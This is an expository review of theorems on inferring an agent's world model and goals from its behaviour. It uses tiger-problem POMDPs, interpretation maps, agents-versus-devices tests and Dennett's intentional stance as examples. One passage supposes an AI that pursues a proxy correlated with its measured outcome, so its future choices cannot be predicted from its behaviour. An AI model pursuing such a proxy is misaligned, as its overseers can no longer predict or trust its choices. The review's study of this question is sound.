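An observer who already knows what the agent wants can often work out how it must understand the world. Suppose the experimenter chooses the probability α that the tiger goes behind the left door and tells the agent this number. The agent hears one growl from the left and has one action. With the original rewards, it should open the right door if its belief that the tiger is on the left is above 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1. The experimenter raises α gradually until the agent switches from listening to opening the door. At the switching point,

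α/(1 − α) × q/(1 − q) = 9,

where q is again the accuracy the agent attributes to its hearing. If the agent switches at α = 0.61, q must be 0.85. If it switches at 0.32, q must be 0.95.

Richens and Everitt turned this idea into a general theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Levine explains the theorem using a thermostat. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a room that is already too cold. An agent that kept succeeding after many such changes would have to take account of what causes what.

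In the theorem, a diagram shows which variables affect which others and which determine the agent's utility. The experimenter may change how any variable behaves or hide some of the agent's observations, and tells the agent what she has done. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. The model is exact when δ is zero, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. To prove this, one mixes pairs of changes in varying proportions, finds the proportion at which the agent's choice switches, and solves an equation like the one above for each unknown probability. This works for almost all diagrams, and the exceptions involve coincidences such as exact ties.

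The experimenter has to know the agent's utility. If she did not know the penalty L, the equation for the tiger agent would have two unknowns:

α/(1 − α) × q/(1 − q) = (L − 1)/11.

Switching at α = 0.32 would fit an agent that thinks its hearing is 95% accurate and has a penalty L of 100. It would also fit one that knows its true accuracy and has a penalty of about 31. The experimenter could tell the two apart by hiding the growl, because then only L affects when the agent switches. The first would switch at 0.90 and the second at 0.73. But this test assumes that the agent maximises expected reward. Levine notes that it is impossible to recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

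The theorem's setting is also simpler than a POMDP. The agent's decision affects its score but not the variables that the score depends on, so the agent never has to plan for a chain of consequences. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with an extension to sequential decisions. The original proof also assumes that the experimenter can ask about the agent's policy any number of times and get exact answers. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments she would need if she had to work from the agent's actual, random choices.

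### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that plan ahead. The agent sees the full state of the world, and its environment stays the same, but the experimenter can give it many different goals. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

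The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot that tries to move east succeeds with a probability of 0.9. The experimenter asks it to choose "left" or "right" as its first action and then try the move ten times. A robot that chose "left" achieves the goal if at most k of the ten moves work, and one that chose "right" achieves it if more than k work. A perfect agent will choose "right" for every k up to 8, because there is a 74% chance that at least nine moves will work. It will choose "left" when k is 9, because there is a 65% chance that at least one move will fail. The switch at 9 shows that the probability of a successful move is about 9 in 10.

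In general, the experimenter can use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate T̂ of any transition probability T, with an error of at most

√(2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When T = 0.9, the error is at most 0.045 for an agent that achieves goals of depth 101 with at least 90% of the best possible probability. If the agent achieves only 10% of the best possible probability, the limit rises to 0.13 at the same depth but is 0.013 for goals of depth 10,001. An agent that usually fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it can sometimes achieve very deep goals.

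The agent may know little about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error limit is 0.014 even for a perfect agent at depth 101, so the limit is larger than the probability itself. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not encode any model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the next step, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

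They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem recovers the true transition probabilities because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds. An observer interested in mental states may care more about the agent's own model, which can be wrong, as with Wu and colleagues' foraging animal. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers this model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to it, whether or not the agent succeeds. This variant assumes that the agent has a model. Neither version shows how the agent stores the information or whether the agent uses it to plan.

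### What changes when the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues left partially observable environments as an open question. Two papers in 2026 answered it in different ways.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the state. The agent's probability of success must now be more than half of the best possible. Otherwise it could pick a side of every bet by tossing a coin, and the experimenter would learn nothing from its choices.

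Cifuentes calls his result for hidden states "somewhat counterintuitive", because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states. After choosing a side of the bet, the agent can wander at random, and with no time limit it will eventually make all the required attempts, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. It needs knowledge only for the first choice, which depends on the true transition probability. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent for which everything looked the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about the hidden states. Cifuentes expects that the result might fail if the agent had a reason to hurry.

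In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) defines goals in terms of observations. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so an agent's success at these goals does not reveal the transition probabilities of the hidden process. Nayebi shows that success does require the agent to remember enough to distinguish histories that lead to different predictions.

The tiger problem shows why. The next growl will come from the left with a probability of 0.745 after one growl from the left, and 0.255 after one growl from the right. An agent betting on the side of the next growl must bet the same way in both cases if it cannot remember which growl it heard, so it will choose the worse bet half the time on average. By Nayebi's formula, this lowers its probability of success by about 33% relative to the best possible. An agent with a smaller reduction must have some memory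 of the growl.

Success at such bets is evidence for something like a belief state, but only as far as the bets test it. The agent may store predictions of growls without representing tigers, as in a predictive state representation. It can also treat different histories as the same if no bet requires it to tell them apart. Unlike the 2025 theorem, Nayebi's results require good performance only on average over the tests, so an agent may fail some of them badly.

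In the earlier theorems, the experimenter tells the agent which task it faces and then compares its choices across tasks. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* instead considers an agent that has to discover the task from its own experience. Any information about the world that such an agent needs must be in its memory.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

People often infer an agent's model or goal to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far this is possible. They assume that an AI system maximises a known utility according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where people have observed it.

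They give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Some patients have a particular blood pressure level, called level 1. The AI will now also treat patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. Which treatment will it prefer?

In the original data, 40% of patients were at level 1 naturally. Treatment A worked for all of them and treatment B for half. The other 60% had a different blood pressure, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment once the drug changes it. The AI might believe that only treatment A would work for them, or that only treatment B would. The difference it expects between A's success rate and B's would be 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 under the first belief and 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 under the second. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done so far, so an observer cannot predict its choice.

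The observer could predict the AI's choice if the new conditions were more like the old ones. If 90% of the original patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, treatment A would have an advantage of at least 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 under any belief that fits the data, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose it. Observing the AI in several environments can also narrow the range of possible beliefs.

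Weaker assumptions widen the range. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the example for an AI whose model may differ slightly from the observed probabilities, and the possible advantage of treatment A then runs from −0.55 to 0.88. They also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something correlated with the measured outcome rather than the outcome itself. The observer may still be able to set useful limits if she knows how close the correlation is. If she knows nothing about it, she cannot infer anything from the AI's behaviour about what it will prefer. The same is true if the AI learns that its environment has changed in some respect but neither it nor the observer knows how.

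Even in familiar conditions, behaviour does not reveal some of an AI's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have had the same outcome if she had belonged to a different group. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with this belief and also with the belief that changing the person's group would make a large difference, because nobody observes the same person as a member of both groups.

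## When a physical system can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals

Inverse planning assumes that the system under study is an agent. Few people would apply it to a falling stone, but it is hard to say exactly which systems are agents. Daniel Dennett's test is which way of describing a system best predicts its behaviour. An observer takes the physical stance when she predicts a system from physical laws and its composition, and the intentional stance when she treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*).

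*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of three systems. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

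Biehl and Virgo judge an interpretation by its consistency rather than its predictions. They suppose that the observer already knows how the system works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption. The observer then asks whether she can assign beliefs and goals to the system's internal states without contradicting what those states do.

### Interpretation maps

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced the idea. Its "machine" has internal states, receives inputs, and moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend on the input. An interpretation map ψ assigns a belief ψ(m) to each internal state m. The observer also chooses an internal model, which consists of the transition and observation probabilities that the machine is interpreted as assuming. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine can move from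 m to m' on receiving input o, ψ(m') is the belief that Bayes's rule gives when ψ(m) is updated on observing o.

One of their machines stores only a whole number k, which goes up by 1 for one kind of input and down by 1 for the other. It could be counting growls from the left and right. If the observer supposes that each growl comes from the correct side 75% of the time, the map is

ψ(m = k) = 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ),

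where the right-hand side is the probability that the tiger is on the left. (The formula printed in the paper contains a slip, since its two probabilities add up to a half.) A lead of one encodes a belief of 0.75 and a lead of two encodes 0.9, exactly as Bayes's rule requires. The machine itself only adds and subtracts.

Nothing about the counter requires an observer to assume 75%. If she assumes 85% instead, she will read a lead of two as a belief of 0.97. If she assumes that echoes usually reverse the direction of the sound, she can read the same state as a belief of 0.03. All these maps are consistent, and examining the counter more closely will not help her choose between them.

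Another machine counts each kind of input separately. Suppose it has received ten of one kind and eight of the other. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin, starting with every bias equally likely. Under this interpretation, it expects the first kind next with probability 0.55. The observer can also interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that produces the first kind 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time. Under that interpretation, the probability is 0.70.

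The condition depends only on the machine, not on its surroundings. Even if rain is dripping on the counter's microphone and no tiger has ever been near it, the counter still has a consistent interpretation as having beliefs about a tiger. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with the original work on the free-energy principle, which derives the system's model from its actual environment, so the model cannot differ from the environment.

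The condition is extremely demanding in one respect. Every machine has a trivial interpretation in which its belief never changes, and even a tiny chance of random transitions can rule out all others. Suppose the counter has a limited number of states, and every input has a one-in-a-million chance of moving it to any of them. Any state may then follow a growl from the left. Bayes's rule allows only one new belief after the growl, so all the states must encode that same belief, and the belief can never change. The size of the chance makes no difference, because the condition depends only on which transitions are possible.

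Some noise is harmless, because several physical states can encode the same belief and a machine may move among them at random. But if a nervous system had even a tiny chance of going from any state to any other, its beliefs would never change. This seems to be a fault in the requirement of exact updating rather than a fact about nervous systems. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions could be written for approximate updating but do not supply them.

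The condition is very lenient about inputs that the machine's supposed belief rules out. Bayes's rule gives no answer in such cases, so any next state is acceptable. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine with three states. One encodes complete uncertainty between two possibilities, and each of the others encodes certainty of one of them. Once in a state of certainty, the machine may respond to contrary evidence in any way, even at random, without making the interpretation inconsistent. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a stricter definition could require sensible beliefs after such inputs.

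### Adding goals and actions

A machine that only updates beliefs is not yet an agent, so Biehl and Virgo add outputs. In their machines, the output depends only on the internal state. Write ω(m) for the output in state m, and π*(b) for the optimal action at belief b in some POMDP. The machine "can be interpreted as solving" that POMDP if an interpretation map satisfies two conditions:

- when the machine in state m produces the action ω(m), receives an observation o that its belief allows, and moves to m', the belief ψ(m') is the Bayesian update of ψ(m) given that action and observation;
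- ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)) for every state m.

The counter that solves Kaelbling and colleagues' repeating version of the tiger problem is a simple example that meets both conditions. It has five states, from −2 to 2. It listens in the middle three, opens the right door at 2 and the left door at −2, and returns to 0 after opening either door. If listening is 85% accurate, the states encode, in order, beliefs of 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. Opening a door moves the tiger at random, so returning to a belief of 0.5 is the correct update.

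The counter receives growls as input but no rewards. The rewards of 10 and −100, the doors and the tiger are all part of the interpretation. If someone emptied both rooms, the counter would go on opening doors, and an observer could still interpret it as seeking treasure. Its actions have to be optimal only in the POMDP that the observer attributes to it, and they might be pointless or harmful in the real building.

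Adding actions narrows the possible interpretations but doesn't leave only one. In the version of the tiger problem where opening a door ends the task, a counter might open a door only once one side has a lead of three. This policy is best for an agent that thinks its hearing is 85% accurate and has a penalty of 100 for meeting the tiger, but also for one that thinks its hearing is 75% accurate and has a penalty of 50.

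### A machine built from Sondik's example

To show that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo build one from an example in a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. The example has two hidden states, two actions and two possible inputs. The machine's internal state is a number m from 0 to 1, and the map assigns probability m to hidden state 1. The machine takes action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

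| Internal state | Action | Next state after input 1 | Next state after input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

These moves follow from Bayes's rule. At m = 0 the machine is certain of hidden state 2. Action 1 then leads to either hidden state with probability 0.5. Input 1 has a probability of 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, which gives weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and a new belief of 0.25 in state 1. At m = 1, action 2 also leads to either hidden state with probability 0.5, but input 1 now has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The weights are 0.45 and 0.20, and the new belief in state 1 is about 0.69.

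The second condition runs into trouble, because the payoffs have the wrong sign.

| | Payoff in hidden state 1 | Payoff in hidden state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Action 2 | 0 | −3 |

The rule makes sense only if these numbers are costs for the machine to minimise, although Biehl and Virgo call them rewards. When the machine is certain of state 1, it takes action 2, which gives 0, although 4 is available. When it is certain of state 2, it takes action 1, which gives −4, although −3 is available. If the numbers were rewards, both choices would be mistakes, and later rewards would not make up for them. Sondik probably intended the numbers as costs, since his title refers to "Discounted Costs". Biehl and Virgo rely on his paper for the proof that the rule is optimal.

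Even with the sign corrected, the switching point does not match the printed probabilities, which put the best point for switching actions between 0.16 and 0.20 for any discount factor. Swapping 0.2 and 0.8 in both the transition probabilities and the input probabilities for state 1 under action 1 nearly removes the mismatch. The switching point is then 0.119 with γ = 0.9, so the appendix probably contains a copying error.

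These errors invalidate the example, but they don't affect the definition. For any POMDP with an optimal policy, one can satisfy both conditions by building a machine whose internal states are the beliefs themselves and whose outputs are the optimal actions.

### Attributing goals from behaviour alone

McGregor and colleagues drop the assumption that the observer can see inside the system. She knows only its complete policy, including how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. She then looks for an environment and a goal that would make this policy optimal. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the environment is usually given, but here she can invent it.

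The goal is also simpler than a reward function. The system is supposed to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once, and it receives no signal when it succeeds. McGregor and colleagues call an environment with a success condition a "teleo-environment", which represents both the system's beliefs and its goal.

This kind of goal changes how the attributed beliefs update. Suppose a hiker has to warn a village of a flood. She thinks there is an 80% chance that her radio works, and a working radio gets each message through 90% of the time. She sends one message and hears nothing back, as she would whether or not it got through. She can now send it again or walk to the village, which she has a 50% chance of reaching in time.

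Her ordinary belief that the radio works is still 0.8, so a second message has a 72% chance of getting through. She should walk even though walking has only a 50% chance of success, because sending one message and then walking warns the village with a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for sending two messages. Her next action matters only if the first message did not arrive, so she should plan for that case, in which the probability that the radio works is only 0.08/(0.08 + 0.20) ≈ 0.29.

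McGregor and colleagues use the term "value-laden filtering" for this updating on the assumption that success has not yet occurred. Their example of environments X and Y also uses it. They prove that if a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after any possible sequence of actions and observations, the rest of the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way.

The result shows that an observer may always attribute this updated belief to the system. The observer may usually attribute many other beliefs instead, so the result does not imply that the system's belief must change in this way.

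The result can fail for agents with limited abilities. According to McGregor and colleagues, it still holds if, for any two policies the agent can carry out, it can also follow the first until a particular history has occurred and then switch to the second. Agents with too little memory, such as the absent-minded driver, may be unable to do this because they cannot recognise that the history has occurred.

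### What the triviality theorem shows

An observer can make any deterministic policy the only optimal one by supposing that the system believes any departure from it would be fatal. McGregor and colleagues also prove the converse, that a random policy is never the only optimal one. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, so it can be optimal only if each of them is optimal too. This argument fails for agents with limited memory, as the driver example shows. Every system still has some interpretation, because a random policy is optimal for a trivial goal, such as one that no action can affect.

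Requiring an interpretation to fit a system's internal states does not rule out trivial interpretations. Any machine with finitely many inputs whose next state never depends on chance satisfies Biehl and Virgo's conditions under the following interpretation. The hidden world is an exact copy of the machine, driven by the same inputs, and each internal state encodes certainty about the copy's state. The reward is 1 for the output that the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. A traffic light can therefore be interpreted as an agent that knows exactly where it is in its cycle and wants to show the colour that it shows. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same idea in their reward function that rewards an agent for doing whatever it does.

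The definition can also exclude systems that look much more like agents. If a finite machine can move at random from any state to any other, whatever its input, all its states must encode the same belief. The optimal policy gives one action for each belief, so the machine can qualify only if its output never changes. A robot that pursued its goal skilfully but had a tiny chance of such random errors would therefore not qualify, even though the traffic light does.

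Finding some consistent set of beliefs and goals is therefore no evidence that a system is an agent, but this doesn't make all attributions equally good. To write down the trivial attribution for a traffic light, an observer needs its complete timetable, which already lets her predict everything it does. Adding that the light wants to follow the timetable doesn't make prediction any easier. Saying that a program wants to win at Go does, because it predicts good moves in positions that nobody has seen the program play. Dennett's word "usefully" was meant to exclude trivial attributions, which a test of consistency alone allows.

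McGregor and colleagues' framework can identify the permissible attributions, but not the useful ones.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues address that gap by making the two stances compete. Their observer holds two sets of explanations for a system's behaviour. "Devices" map inputs directly to outputs. "Agents" choose outputs that serve a goal, with occasional errors. She starts with equal probabilities for the two sets and applies Bayes's rule to what the system does:

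P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The tests use a triangle moving on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move can depend only on what is directly in front of it and its last move. This still allows about 10¹⁴ fixed rules, and the prior spreads probability over all of them. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest path. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability each set gave to the moves, so lower is better.

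| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | 0.99999 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

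The third row shows that an agent can perform badly and still be recognisable as an agent, as long as its goal is hard enough to reach by accident. The fourth row's result depends on the experimenters' decision to let agents change goals occasionally. With fixed goals, the agent's score was 92.1, and the same path would have looked like a device's.

The verdicts also depend on which goals the observer considers. A night watchman doing his rounds goes in circles for a reason, but an observer whose only candidate goals involve four balloons has to classify him as a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

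*Formalising the intentional stance 2* questions whether behaviour can separate agents from other systems in this way, since every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal. The two results are compatible, however, because the theorem shows that an agent description always exists, while Orseau and colleagues ask whether that description is more probable than a mechanical one. A goal tailored to fit one path should have a tiny prior probability, so a description that relies on it would rarely be the more probable. The theorem does rule out a classification that holds for every observer, whatever goals and mechanisms she considers plausible.

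### Agents as systems that would adapt

Another way to exclude trivial agents is to consider what a system would do if the world worked differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water almost as well as possible, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

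The main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Trying to go right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and trying to go left finds it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse will start trying to go left. It will also try to go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips.

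Experiments like these can also reveal what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes, which real animals don't always do.

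They make two criticisms of Orseau and colleagues' approach. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, describing them in terms of a goal is no shorter than listing them. And an observer who considers only what a system actually does may mistake the rock for an agent.

Under the adaptation test, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it does not adapt when someone connects it to a cooler instead of a heater. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

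The five-state tiger counter shows how far the adaptation test is from Biehl and Virgo's definition, which ignores how a machine came about. If hearing became only 65% accurate, the best policy would be to wait for a lead of five, but the counter would still open a door at a lead of two. The counter satisfies Biehl and Virgo's conditions but fails the adaptation test, unless the system being tested includes the engineer, who would have designed the counter differently for less accurate hearing.

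Whether a system adapts its policy or merely follows it depends partly on how the modeller describes it. In a Bayes-adaptive POMDP version of the tiger problem, for example, the agent treats the accuracy of its hearing as part of the hidden state. After a run of contradictory growls it listens for longer, but its policy, defined as a rule for responding to histories, has not changed. A test for adaptation is most useful when the experimenter specifies in advance which changes the system should be able to detect.

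### Whether agency is in the eye of the beholder

All these proposals draw on Dennett, and many philosophers object to his starting point. If being an agent just means that an observer can usefully treat a system as one, then agency seems to depend on the observer. A realist holds that whether someone has beliefs is a fact about that person, even if nobody ever tries to predict what they do.

List wants to keep Dennett's method while accepting the realist's point, so he treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as its definition. In the same way, a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Physicists similarly believe that gravity is real because it explains so much, rather than treating it as just a way of talking.

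A system can have a correct description at more than one level. Describing it in mental terms is justified if changes in its beliefs and goals make a systematic difference to what it does, so that beliefs and goals explain its actions better than the underlying details do. Tsvilodub and colleagues provide this kind of evidence in an experiment where inserting a different belief into a language model changed its recommendations. A sceptic may object that a computer program is only a mechanism, however convenient it is to speak of its goals. List replies that the same argument would rule out human agency, since people consist of cells that have no beliefs.

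List's reply works best where one interpretation clearly explains more than its rivals. It is harder to apply to the tiger counter that waits for a lead of three. An interpretation with a believed accuracy of 85% and a penalty of 100 explains the counter's behaviour as well as one with 75% and 50, so explanatory success doesn't favour either. A realist has to find some further fact that decides between them or accept that there is no answer. Virgo and colleagues suggest that this fact might be that the counter's designer intended one interpretation or, in an animal, that evolution selected for it.
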